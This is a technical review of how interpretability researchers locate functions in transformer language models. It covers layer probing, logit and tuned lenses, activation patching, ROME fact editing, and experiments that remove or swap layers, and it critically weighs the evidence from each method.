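# Locating functions in neural networks: by layer, by component and by functional signature

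## What it means to locate a function in a network

Localising a function in a neural network means trying to identify which part of the trained network the function depends on, or which part represents the information it needs. Training adjusts a language model's numerical weights until the model predicts text well. Nobody programs in separate routines for grammar or the locations of landmarks, so researchers have to look for such routines after training, and they may not exist.

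The three approaches pick out parts of a network in different ways. Layer-based mapping identifies parts by depth, as in "syntax sits in the early layers". Component-based mapping identifies them by type of machinery, as in "feed-forward blocks store facts". Functional-signature mapping identifies the parts that react more strongly to one class of input than to another, wherever they are in the network. Most of the evidence concerns transformers, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard architecture for the GPT, Gemini and Claude models.

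### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". GPT models split "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so the prompt has seven tokens.

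Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its identity and position. That vector is the first state of the residual stream, the running sum of vectors at that position. The network then consists of a stack of blocks, also called layers, and each block adds two things to the stream. With $h_i^{(l)}$ for the stream at token $i$ after block $l$, Meng and colleagues write

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

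where $a$ comes from attention and $m$ from the feed-forward network, often called the MLP. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps inside a block. For the last token, "downtown", they run as follows.

1. A normalisation step rescales a copy of the stream vector. Modern models do this before attention and again before the feed-forward network.
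2. Each attention head computes a weight for every token from "The" up to "downtown"; the weights sum to one. The head multiplies each token's vector by its own matrices, takes the weighted sum and adds the result to the stream at "downtown". A head with most of its weight on "le" would carry information about the tower to the end of the sentence.
3. The feed-forward network works on "downtown" alone. It multiplies the vector by a first matrix and passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, which gives the activations of its neurons. Every neuron has a fixed output vector. The network scales each output vector by the neuron's activation, sums them and adds the sum to the stream.

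After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream at "downtown" into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Some models have blocks with several parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token.

Papers in the field say that components "read from" and "write to" the residual stream, meaning only that they take it as input and add their output to it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the stream is therefore the only channel through which components affect each other across layers and positions. Because the stream is a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can split the final logits into one contribution per head and per feed-forward network, if they hold the last normalisation's scale factor fixed.

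The same additivity makes a phrase like "in layer 15" ambiguous. It can mean what block 15 added to the stream, or it can mean the state of the stream after block 15. That state contains the original token vector and the output of every block so far, so block 15 may have contributed nothing to a function found there.

The meaning of "unit" also varies between studies. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" for the values after the non-linear function and "unit" or "dimension" for single coordinates anywhere else, while other studies call any coordinate a unit. In a purely linear stretch of a network, one could rotate the coordinates and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output, so no single coordinate is special there. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so the same rotation would generally change the output. Neurons are therefore more likely to mean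 something on their own, though superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons, limits this.

### Naming by place and naming by response

Researchers can identify part of a network by its position or by how it responds, much as someone in an office building can be identified as the person in "the third office on the left" or as "whoever answers the phone." Anyone with a floor plan can find the third office without knowing what happens inside, but finding out who answers the phone requires calling. The two descriptions may fit the same person today and different people next month, and two people may answer the phone, or nobody. In another building, the third office on the left may be a storage room, but it still makes sense to ask who answers the phone.

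Interpretability papers name parts of a network by location or by function, and sometimes use both kinds of name for one part. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) invent a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Its head L0H0 (layer 0, head 0) copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and its neuron L1N42 raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. "L0H0" is an address, and can't be used to infer anything about head 0 in a different network. They also call L0H0 a "previous-token head", which describes a role that heads in many networks could fill.

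Layers, heads, feed-forward blocks and experts are locations in a network. Functional-signature mapping instead selects parts of the network by how they respond, a procedure borrowed from brain imaging. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, describe how neuroscientists find the brain's language network by scanning people as they process well-formed sentences and lists of non-words, then keeping the regions that respond more to the sentences. A standard contrast of this sort is called a functional localizer. It yields a correlation, so a region it picks out may respond to sentences without helping to process them.

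### What a localisation claim has to state

For others to be able to check a claim about where a function is located, the claim must specify the function, the task used as a proxy for it, the units, the maximum number of units and the evidence. "Truthfulness is in these heads" omits most of these details. Two well-known claims differ greatly on these points. One is the account of factual recall by Meng and colleagues. The other locates truthfulness in a small set of attention heads, and *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests it.

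| | Factual recall (Meng and colleagues) | Truthfulness (as Wang and Veitch tested it) |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Recalling a property of a named subject | Giving true answers where people hold misconceptions |
| Task | 1,000 factual statements | TruthfulQA, 817 questions |
| Units | Feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token, GPT-2 XL | Attention-head outputs, Alpaca-7B |
| Budget | A range of middle layers | 16 of 1,024 heads |
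| Evidence | Restoring the activations brings back the answer | Probe accuracy, then steering at the chosen heads |

The choice of task affects what an experiment locates more than it may seem. Heimersheim and Nanda consider replacing a model's activations on the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with activations from a second prompt. If the second prompt is the Italian translation, the experiment finds parts that handle the language. If it is "The Louvre is in", the experiment finds parts that handle the landmark. Comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" finds the parts that determine which attribute the model recalls. Each experiment locates a different function, but any of them could be summarized in a sentence beginning "the model represents the fact in...".

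It is also easy to overlook how many layers an experiment restores. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers tracing feed-forward layers in practice restore a window of adjacent layers at once. The paper uses ten layers in one of its illustrations and five in its main experiments. An effect plotted "at layer 15" may therefore come from the whole window.

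### Ablation, patching, and what they establish

To find out whether a part of a network matters, researchers interfere with it. The bluntest method is zero ablation, which sets the part's activation to zero while the rest of the network runs as usual. Hanna and colleagues explain that activations are seldom zero in normal use. If performance drops, the part may have mattered, or the later layers may just have received input unlike any in training. Mean ablation substitutes the part's average activation over a dataset, which is less disruptive but can still produce an unnatural state. Activation patching substitutes the part's activation on another actual input. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score answers), offers zero ablation and activation patching but not mean ablation, and recommends zero ablation only where no contrasting pair of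 inputs exists.

Patching can be done in two directions, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. Both need a clean prompt that the model answers correctly and a corrupted prompt that it answers incorrectly.

- **Noising** puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the answer breaks, the clean activation was necessary.
- **Denoising** puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the answer comes back, that activation was sufficient to restore it.

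Suppose a component C gives the right output only when A and B both do. Noising either A or B breaks the answer, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B is still corrupt. If C instead needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the answer, and noising A alone does no harm, because B still gives the right output. A researcher who tests one component at a time will miss A and B in the first case if they only denoise, and in the second if they only noise.

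Both patterns occur in real networks. In some models, when researchers ablate a head that normally performs a function, a previously idle "backup" head restores much of the lost effect; Heimersheim and Nanda cite about 70%. Ablation then makes the original head look less important than it was.

Showing that a component is sufficient also establishes less than it appears to. In the Nobel Prize toy example, denoising the neuron L1N42 restores "Prize" by itself, while denoising the head L0H0 does not. The head still matters, but the neuron's clean activation already includes the head's contribution, so the head does not need to be restored as well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to the step from "changing these components changes the behaviour" to "these components are the mechanism", because other pathways might produce the behaviour equally well.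 It is also stricter than Heimersheim and Nanda about necessity, which it treats as a question about what would have happened on a specific input. An average over many inputs does not answer that question. The paper recommends patching in both directions as a practical step towards closing the gap between the evidence and these claims.

Circuits are meant to have both properties. Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the minimal subgraph of a model whose ablation destroys performance on a task and which can do the task when everything outside it is ablated. It is generally no more than 5% of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda are more cautious and say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest such subgraph.

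A patch can also change the answer through a route that the model does not ordinarily use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) examines this problem in patches that change an activation along a single direction. Such a direction can combine two unrelated parts, one that differs between the inputs but has no effect downstream, and one that could affect the output but does not normally carry the information. Patching along the combined direction then changes the answer through the second part.

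### Readable, causal, editable

"The fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle is stored in the middle layers" can mean at least three things. A survey preprint from August 2026 calls them representational, causal and editable localisation, and argues that much of the disagreement over where knowledge is located comes from failing to distinguish them.

The fact is **readable** from a part if a probe, a small classifier trained on the part's activations, can recover it. To test this, the researcher needs many landmarks and their cities, with some held back from training so that the probe cannot pass by memorising the answers.

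The fact is **causal** at a part if interfering there changes the model's output about the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues ran each prompt normally, then with random noise added to the subject's token vectors, then with the same noise but one internal state restored to its value from the normal run. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

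The fact is **editable** at a part if changing the part's weights changes the answer. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, treats one matrix of a mid-layer feed-forward network as a memory that maps keys to values. It takes the neuron activations at the end of "Space Needle" as the key, searches for an output vector that makes the model produce "Paris", and computes the smallest disturbance to the matrix that makes it map the key to that vector. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, such edits succeeded in 99.8% of cases. Plain fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited statement is weak evidence that the site was special.

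A probe can read information from a part of a network that has no causal effect on the answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count shapes in simple images. In the final layers, probes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy from the image patches that contained objects, yet swapping those activations between images left the model's answer unchanged. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result on a language-like task. Nesting depth stays decodable on unfamiliar bracket strings, but ablating the directions the probe uses has almost no effect on behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the features most closely aligned with a truthfulness probe changed a language model's behaviour only about a third as often as features chosen using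 activation statistics.

Huang and Chang also found the reverse in the middle layers. When they replaced the activation of a square in a one-object image with that of the same square in a two-object image, the answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes could recover little about the count from such activations. This is weaker evidence than the final-layer result because the probes did not fail entirely, a linear probe can miss information held in another form, and Huang and Chang call their explanation preliminary.

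Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew and compared each fact's causal tracing effect with how well it could be edited. If facts are best edited where tracing finds them, the two scores should rise together. At layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. Average edit scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues tentatively suggest that a strong edit at one layer can override what other layers have accumulated. They tested two models of modest size on short English prompts, so larger models might differ.

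A part of a network can also affect the output without having weights of its own to edit. In the tracing results of Meng and colleagues, the residual stream at the final token, just before the prediction, has a large effect, as it must, because the model computes its answer from that state. But the state is a sum of other parts' outputs. Changing it through weights requires choosing one of those parts to edit, and the causal result does not identify which one.

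Wang and Veitch challenged the inference that if editing a component changes a behavior, the behavior is located there. The original method trained a probe on each of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads, took the 16 most accurate and pushed their activations in a "truthful" direction. Random heads did far worse with this method, which seemed to be good evidence that the chosen heads were the right location. Wang and Veitch instead used training to find the best edit they could for whichever heads they selected. Sixteen random heads then often did as well as the chosen sixteen, and about as well as tuning the output matrices of all the heads. When they edited 24 randomly drawn heads one at a time, five each matched the full result, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The probe-selected heads still did slightly better on multiple-choice scores, which may mean that they matter for the probabilities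 the model assigns but not for what it writes.

In that case, the part is editable but not very readable. It is less clear whether a part can be readable but resistant to editing. According to the August preprint, this combination is the least studied.

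## Reading information out of each layer

Claims that a layer performs a particular function mostly rest on what can be read from the network's activations at that depth. Researchers record the residual stream after every block, try to recover a piece of information from each recording, and compare the results. The information may be a property chosen in advance, such as the tense of a verb, or the model's own prediction, which they can extract before the last block has run. The measurement shows what information is available at a given depth. Researchers need a further argument, which has weak steps, to show that the layers at that depth produced it.

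### Probing one layer at a time

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) followed the typical steps of probing to find where 25 language models represent a word's lemma (its dictionary form) and its inflection (its grammatical form). For example, "walked" shares a lemma with "walk" and an inflection with "jumped".

1. Start from sentences that already carry labels for the lemma and inflection of the target words, and set a fifth of the data aside for testing.
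2. Run every sentence through the model without changing its weights, and save the residual stream at the target word after each block. If the model splits the word into pieces, save the state at the last piece.
3. For each layer separately, train a classifier to predict the label from the saved vector.
4. Score every classifier on the held-out data and plot accuracy against depth.

The simplest classifier is linear. With the saved vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the correct labels as the rows of $Y$, its weights are

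$$W = (X^T X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^T Y$$

where $\lambda$ is a small number that discourages large weights. A linear probe can use only what a weighted sum of coordinates reveals. Li and Subramani also trained a small two-layer network on the same vectors, and they call its advantage in accuracy the linear separability gap. A large gap suggests that the layer holds the information in a form that takes more computation to extract. "Readable" therefore always means readable by a certain kind of probe.

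### The pipeline claim

Some older language software tagged each word with its part of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out the meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for the same order in BERT, an early transformer that processes a whole sentence at once. In each of eight tasks, a probe received the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicted a label, such as the grammatical relation between two words. They then used two methods to assign each task a single depth in the network.

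The first measure is the centre of gravity. The probe receives a weighted mixture of all the layers, and training sets the weights $s^{(\ell)}$, which sum to one. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under those weights:

$$E[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s^{(\ell)}$$

Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on layers 0 to 4 give a centre of gravity of 2. Five equal weights give the same result, so the centre of gravity alone doesn't show whether one layer has more weight than the others.

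The other measure, the expected layer, uses a series of probes. The first has access to layer 0 only (the token vectors before any block has run), the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on. The gain $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement in score when the probe gets access to layer $\ell$, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

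Here is the calculation for an invented five-layer example.

| Layer | Cumulative score | Gain | Layer × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | – | – |
| 1 | 75 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 85 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 88 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 90 | 2 | 8 |

The gains add up to 30 and the products to 52, so the expected layer is 52/30, or about 1.73. This calculation leaves out the 60 points at layer 0. Suppose another task scores 88 from layer 0 through layer 3 and reaches 90 at layer 4. Its expected layer is 4, even though the probe came within 2 points of its final score at layer 0.

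Tenney and colleagues reported that part-of-speech tags came earliest, followed by constituents (phrases), dependencies (grammatical links between words), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). They also found that individual sentences could depart from this order. In one, a player "smoked toronto", and the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place, then relabelled it as an organisation in later layers, after its role in the sentence had become readable. A second 2019 study of BERT, by Jawahar and colleagues, found a similar order, with surface features such as sentence length in the lower layers, syntax in the middle layers and semantics in the upper layers.

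### What was left of the pipeline

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) tested the published numbers statistically. Of the two summary measures, the expected layer correlated very strongly with the order of a classical pipeline across the eight tasks (r = 0.933), but the centre of gravity correlated only weakly (r = 0.319, p = 0.44).

Niu and colleagues also reject the strong correlation as evidence. They argue that averaging layer numbers is a mistake because the numbers are ranks, and the step from layer 1 to layer 2 isn't necessarily the same size as the step from 20 to 21. For the three most semantic tasks, the gains are also spread so widely across layers that their average doesn't identify a particular location. Every task has its largest gain in the first four layers, and six of the eight have it in the first. The tasks differ mostly in how evenly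 the remaining gains are distributed, and a measure of that evenness tracks the pipeline order almost as well as the expected layer does. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit a rival description equally well, in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through the whole network and the semantic information is more evenly spread.

The results of Jawahar and colleagues have a simpler problem. In a 12-layer BERT, probes for the two surface tasks did best at layers 3 and 4. The three syntactic tasks peaked at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the five semantic tasks at 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12. Surface features do come first, but syntax and semantics are hard to tell apart. Some of the peaks are also nearly flat: for the tense of the main verb, layers 6 and 11 differ by 0.3 percentage points. (Whether tense counts as semantics is doubtful too, as Niu and colleagues concede.)

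Niu and colleagues then built a probe, GridLoc, that learns how much weight to put on each layer and each token, separately for every sentence. When they trained it with 20 random seeds, the favoured layer varied across sentences and seeds, but the favoured token was much steadier. A probe for tense put most of its weight on the verb at every layer, and a probe for subject number put it on the subject noun. Position in the sentence was therefore a more reliable guide than layer to where BERT holds this information. The one exception was a probe for parse tree depth, which relied on prepositions at around layer 3 and on nouns at around layer 7. Both are parts of speech and belong to the same stage of the supposed pipeline.

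The choice of examples is also a confounder. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, measured how many tokens each probing question spans, and found that for several tasks longer spans raise the expected layer. At any given span length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. But when they paired long dependencies (nine tokens or more) with short names (three to five tokens), the order reversed. By changing only the mix of lengths, they could obtain 196 of the 5,040 possible orderings of seven tasks, so the measurements still rule out most orderings. A defender of the pipeline could also reply that linking distant words is part of what coreference is. But that reply would weaken the pipeline account, because depth would then track distance in the sentence rather than the level of linguistic analysis.

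Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. In English, a linear probe recovered inflection with 90 to 100% accuracy at every layer, so inflection isn't confined to a particular layer. Lemmas were easiest to recover in the first few layers, and accuracy then fell, from about 90% to 30% in the worst English case, DeBERTa. A two-layer probe's accuracy fell less, which suggests that much of the lemma information changes form with depth rather than disappearing. The contrast between inflection and lemmas appeared in all six languages tested. The largest model has about eight billion parameters, so much larger ones could behave differently.

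*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that models encode syntax in earlier layers than semantics, which its own geometric measurements "partially" confirm. Partial support seems right for now, because there is decent evidence that the most superficial features of a sentence are easiest to read in early layers, but much less evidence that other features follow in a fixed order.

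### Reading the model's own prediction

Probing requires labels. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, requires none. It takes the normalisation and the matrix $W_U$ that turn the last state of the residual stream into logits, and applies them to an earlier state:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{(l)}) = W_U\,[\text{Norm}(h^{(l)})]$$

For "The Space Needle is in downtown", one can apply the logit lens to the state at "downtown" after block 10 and see how highly "Seattle" ranks. However, early states may encode information in a form that the final matrix isn't suited to. The tuned lens is meant to correct for this. For each layer, it learns a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$, and applies the logit lens to $A_l h^{(l)} + b_l$. Training adjusts both to make the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones.

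In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They gave the models openings of Wikipedia passages, recorded the top-ranked token at each layer, and described the pattern they found as "guess-then-refine". After Pythia's first layer, the top token was one of the ten most frequent in the corpus more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. Later layers changed almost 80% of those early predictions. Gupta and colleagues infer that early layers rely on word frequencies because they have gathered little context.

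The frequency guesses may come from the tuned lens rather than the early layers. If an early state contained nothing useful, the lens would still learn to output the model's average prediction through the constant $b_l$, and common words rank highest in that average. The plain logit lens instead ranks rare tokens highest in early layers, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its known failure to decode those layers. They ran two checks on the tuned lens. In the first, its average probability for each token matched the final layer's average, but a lens with no information to work from would also pass. The second gives better evidence that the guesses come from the early layers, though only for one word. They retrained the lens with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common early prediction.

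Three case studies followed.

- **Multiple choice.** On an exam benchmark with the options A to D, and on a sentiment task with the options "positive" and "negative", the valid options rose to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the network. The order among them changed in the second half.
- **Facts.** When the answer took three tokens, as "New York City" does, Pythia's first token reached the top rank at around layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Single-token answers got there at around layer 15. The extra depth for longer answers did not appear when the model's answer was wrong.
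- **Parts of speech.** Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20.

The last result partly follows from the early guesses, because a lens that nearly always outputs common words will be right early whenever the answer is a common word. Gupta and colleagues also measured the layer at which a token entered the top ranks and stayed there, and found the same ordering. This strengthens the result but doesn't show that the model has computed by layer 5 that a determiner must come next.

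### From readable to computed

The inference from a reading to a location needs several premises.

1. A probe or lens recovers property P from the state after layer L.
2. It succeeds because the state represents P, and not because the probe has learned to work P out for itself.
3. The state represents P because block L, or a block close to it, computed P.
4. Later layers use P when they produce the output.

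The first three are enough to say that something is "computed at layer L", but saying that the network performs a function there, such as parsing, also requires the fourth.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a test of whether a probe has learned the task itself. In a control task, each distinct word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "river" might always be 3 and "walk" always 7. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy.

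Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, presents selectivity as a standard check on probes. But low selectivity is hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the control task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the study's other tests indicated the opposite. This is probably because a state that identifies the word also determines the word's random label, so the representation does contain the label. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

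Li and Subramani's lemma probes have this problem. Their accuracy was high, but their selectivity was near zero. Going from "walked" to its lemma is close to looking up a fixed label for a word, and so is the control task. The comparison therefore can't separate the two tasks, and near-zero selectivity doesn't show that the lemma is missing.

A control works better when it targets the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching a state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes at the layers in question beat their controls, in Llama 3.1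 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

Even a perfectly selective probe doesn't establish the third premise, that the layer itself computed the information, because the residual stream also holds the output of earlier blocks. If block 3 makes tense readable and no later block disturbs it, a probe will find tense at layer 30 too. The flat curve for inflection is what one would expect if the network carries the information forward, so it is no reason to think that all 32 blocks of Llama 3.1 8B work on inflection.

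Tenney and colleagues designed cumulative scoring partly to address this, since information that is merely carried forward adds no gain. But the gains are noisy. A probe with access to more layers has at least as much information, so its score should never fall, yet Niu and colleagues point to frequent and substantial drops in the published scores. Tenney and colleagues attribute these drops to overfitting. If so, the probe's training can presumably inflate gains as well as reduce them.

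Pimentel and colleagues point out that BERT can't add information about a sentence by processing it, because everything it computes is a function of the input. What changes from layer to layer is how easily a probe can extract a property at a given token. A smooth curve doesn't show which block made the property easier to extract. A sharp rise at layer L supports only the conclusion that something in block L either moved the information to that token from elsewhere in the sentence or put it into a form the probe can use.

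**Does the network use the information?** Probes can succeed on information that has no effect on the output, as the shape-counting and bracket experiments showed. The same seems to hold for syntax. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that syntax probes fail to explain how well models do on targeted tests of syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, observes that models handle some syntactic phenomena clearly better than others, but that probing results don't reflect those differences. When Li and Subramani tried to change a word's inflection by adding a vector to the stream, the effect weakened in some layers even though the probes were no less accurate there.

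In the multiple-choice study, Gupta and colleagues also intervened on the models. They took the state at the answer position while a model worked on a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer during an exam question. After insertion in the early layers, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but past a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". The transition estimated with the tuned lens was at about the right layer in three of the four models. In Llama3-8B the estimate was too late, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, stayed among the top candidates.

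This is causal evidence that the network has fixed the set of possible answers by a certain depth. But the patch replaces the whole stream at that position, so it doesn't show which blocks are responsible. To find out whether the network depends on a particular block, researchers have to remove that block.

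## Removing and reordering layers

Each transformer block only adds to the residual stream, so a researcher can easily remove one. To skip block $l$, the researcher sets $h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)}$, so the next block receives the stream as it was before block $l$. This zero-ablates the block's attention and feed-forward network together. To swap two neighbouring blocks, the researcher runs block $l+1$ first and then block $l$. In both cases the weights stay the same, and the altered model still outputs a probability for every possible next token.

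Researchers then compare those probabilities with the intact model's. The simplest comparison, top-1 agreement, is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full distributions. With $P$ for the intact model and $Q$ for the altered one, it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

which is zero if the two are identical. Suppose that after "The Space Needle is in downtown" the intact model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.7, "Portland" 0.2 and everything else together 0.1, and that skipping a block changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Top-1 agreement registers no damage, because "Seattle" still comes first. The divergence, with natural logarithms, is about 0.085.

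### Most blocks can go, one at a time

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tried both interventions on every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95% of the intact models' top predictions, which may themselves have been wrong. The study's other measurements also cover Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, for a total of 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

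In every model, skipping or moving the first layer ruined the predictions, spreading the probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though the GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same.

Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors. They describe it as a function of the current token only, which is too strong, because the layer has attention heads that can bring in earlier tokens. The collapse when the first layer is removed shows that later layers depend on what it adds. But the collapse would look much the same whatever the first layer's function was, because the rest of the network has only ever received input that passed through it.

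Lad and colleagues paired each swap with a matching skip, comparing the order 1-2-4-3-5, for example, with 1-2-4-5. Block 4 runs without block 3's output in both cases, and the only difference is whether block 3 runs late or not at all. In the middle of the network, running a block late did less harm than skipping it. Middle blocks therefore still add something useful when they run out of order, which would be hard to explain if each block strictly needed the output of the one before. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the operations can run in either order, and call for more experiments.

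### The four-stage hypothesis

Because the damage was uneven, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models process text in four stages, which they support with different kinds of evidence.

The first stage is *detokenization*, in which the early layers combine the pieces of a word or name into one representation. Attention in these layers goes disproportionately to nearby tokens and spreads out with depth. Lad and colleagues fed models 16-token sequences whose last four tokens made up one word, such as "circumnavigate", and found heads that behave differently on these sequences. In Pythia 2.8B, for example, head 5 of layer 2 attends most strongly from the last piece of the word to the first, and it doesn't do this on sequences without such a word.

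In *feature engineering*, the model builds up information about meaning that it doesn't yet use to choose a token. To test this, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to detect whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell, while the next-token prediction, read with the logit lens, was still very uncertain in the early and middle layers. Together these results are suggestive, but the peak is weak evidence because accuracy on this yes-or-no question stayed between about 50 and 65% in the five models they plot.

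In *prediction ensembling*, which starts around the midpoint, many components each contribute to predicting particular tokens. The evidence comes from the weights. Multiplying a feed-forward neuron's output vector by the final matrix $W_U$ gives the neuron's effect on the logit of every token. Lad and colleagues call a neuron a prediction neuron if most of these effects are near zero and a few are large and positive, and a suppression neuron if the few large effects are negative. Across the 16 models, prediction neurons start to appear around the midpoint and become more common after it.

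Suppression neurons overtake them in the last few layers, which is the basis for the final stage, *residual sharpening*, in which the model removes leftover features and rules out unlikely tokens. The feed-forward output is also largest there. In a separate experiment, Lad and colleagues took stretches of five layers and ran each layer twice in a row. Doing this in the second half of the network made the output distribution narrower than the intact model's. Repeating layers about 80 to 90% of the way through also improved benchmark scores.

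Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) renamed this stage "residual calibration" in the NeurIPS version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, and changed "a framework" in the abstract to "a hypothesis". The new name fits other evidence better, because calibration can raise or lower a model's confidence, while sharpening can only raise it. Joshi (2025) reports a phase in the later layers of several open-weight models in which confidence on the exam benchmark MMLU changes after the model has settled on an answer.

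Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages may take place within one layer, and that the pattern is an average that individual tokens may not follow. They identify the first stage from an attention pattern, the second from a probe and the last two from neuron weights, so no single measurement divides the network into four. A change around the midpoint recurs most clearly, appearing in the logit lens, in the neuron counts and in a comparison of what swapped layers add to the stream. The evidence therefore supports a two-part division better than the full sequence of four.

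### The scoring method changes the answer

Measuring damage by task score instead of agreement on the next token can change which layers seem to matter. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers one at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the altered models on MMLU in three ways. Two use likelihoods, meaning the probability the model assigns to each answer option or to each token of a continuation, and the model doesn't generate any text. In the third, the model generates text until it reaches an answer.

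Under both likelihood methods, only removing the earliest layers did much damage. When the models had to write their answers, removing many middle and deep layers also reduced accuracy substantially. The models and questions were the same, so the scoring method alone changed which layers appeared important.

Song and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning and consistency over long stretches of text require the whole depth of the network. That may be right, but generation is also a harsher test in ways that have little to do with reasoning. Likelihood scoring only compares the options with one another. If the correct answer is B, a damaged model that ranks "the" above all four letters still gets the question right as long as it ranks B above A, C and D. In generation, it would write "the". Random guessing among four options also scores 25%, whereas random text scores close to zero.

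Errors accumulate in generation too, because every token the model writes becomes part of its input. Lad and colleagues report that a model with one block missing agrees with the intact model on up to 95% of tokens. Even at 95%, if the disagreements are independent, the chance of writing a 100-token answer without any is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Many disagreements would be harmless, but a single wrong digit can spoil a calculation.

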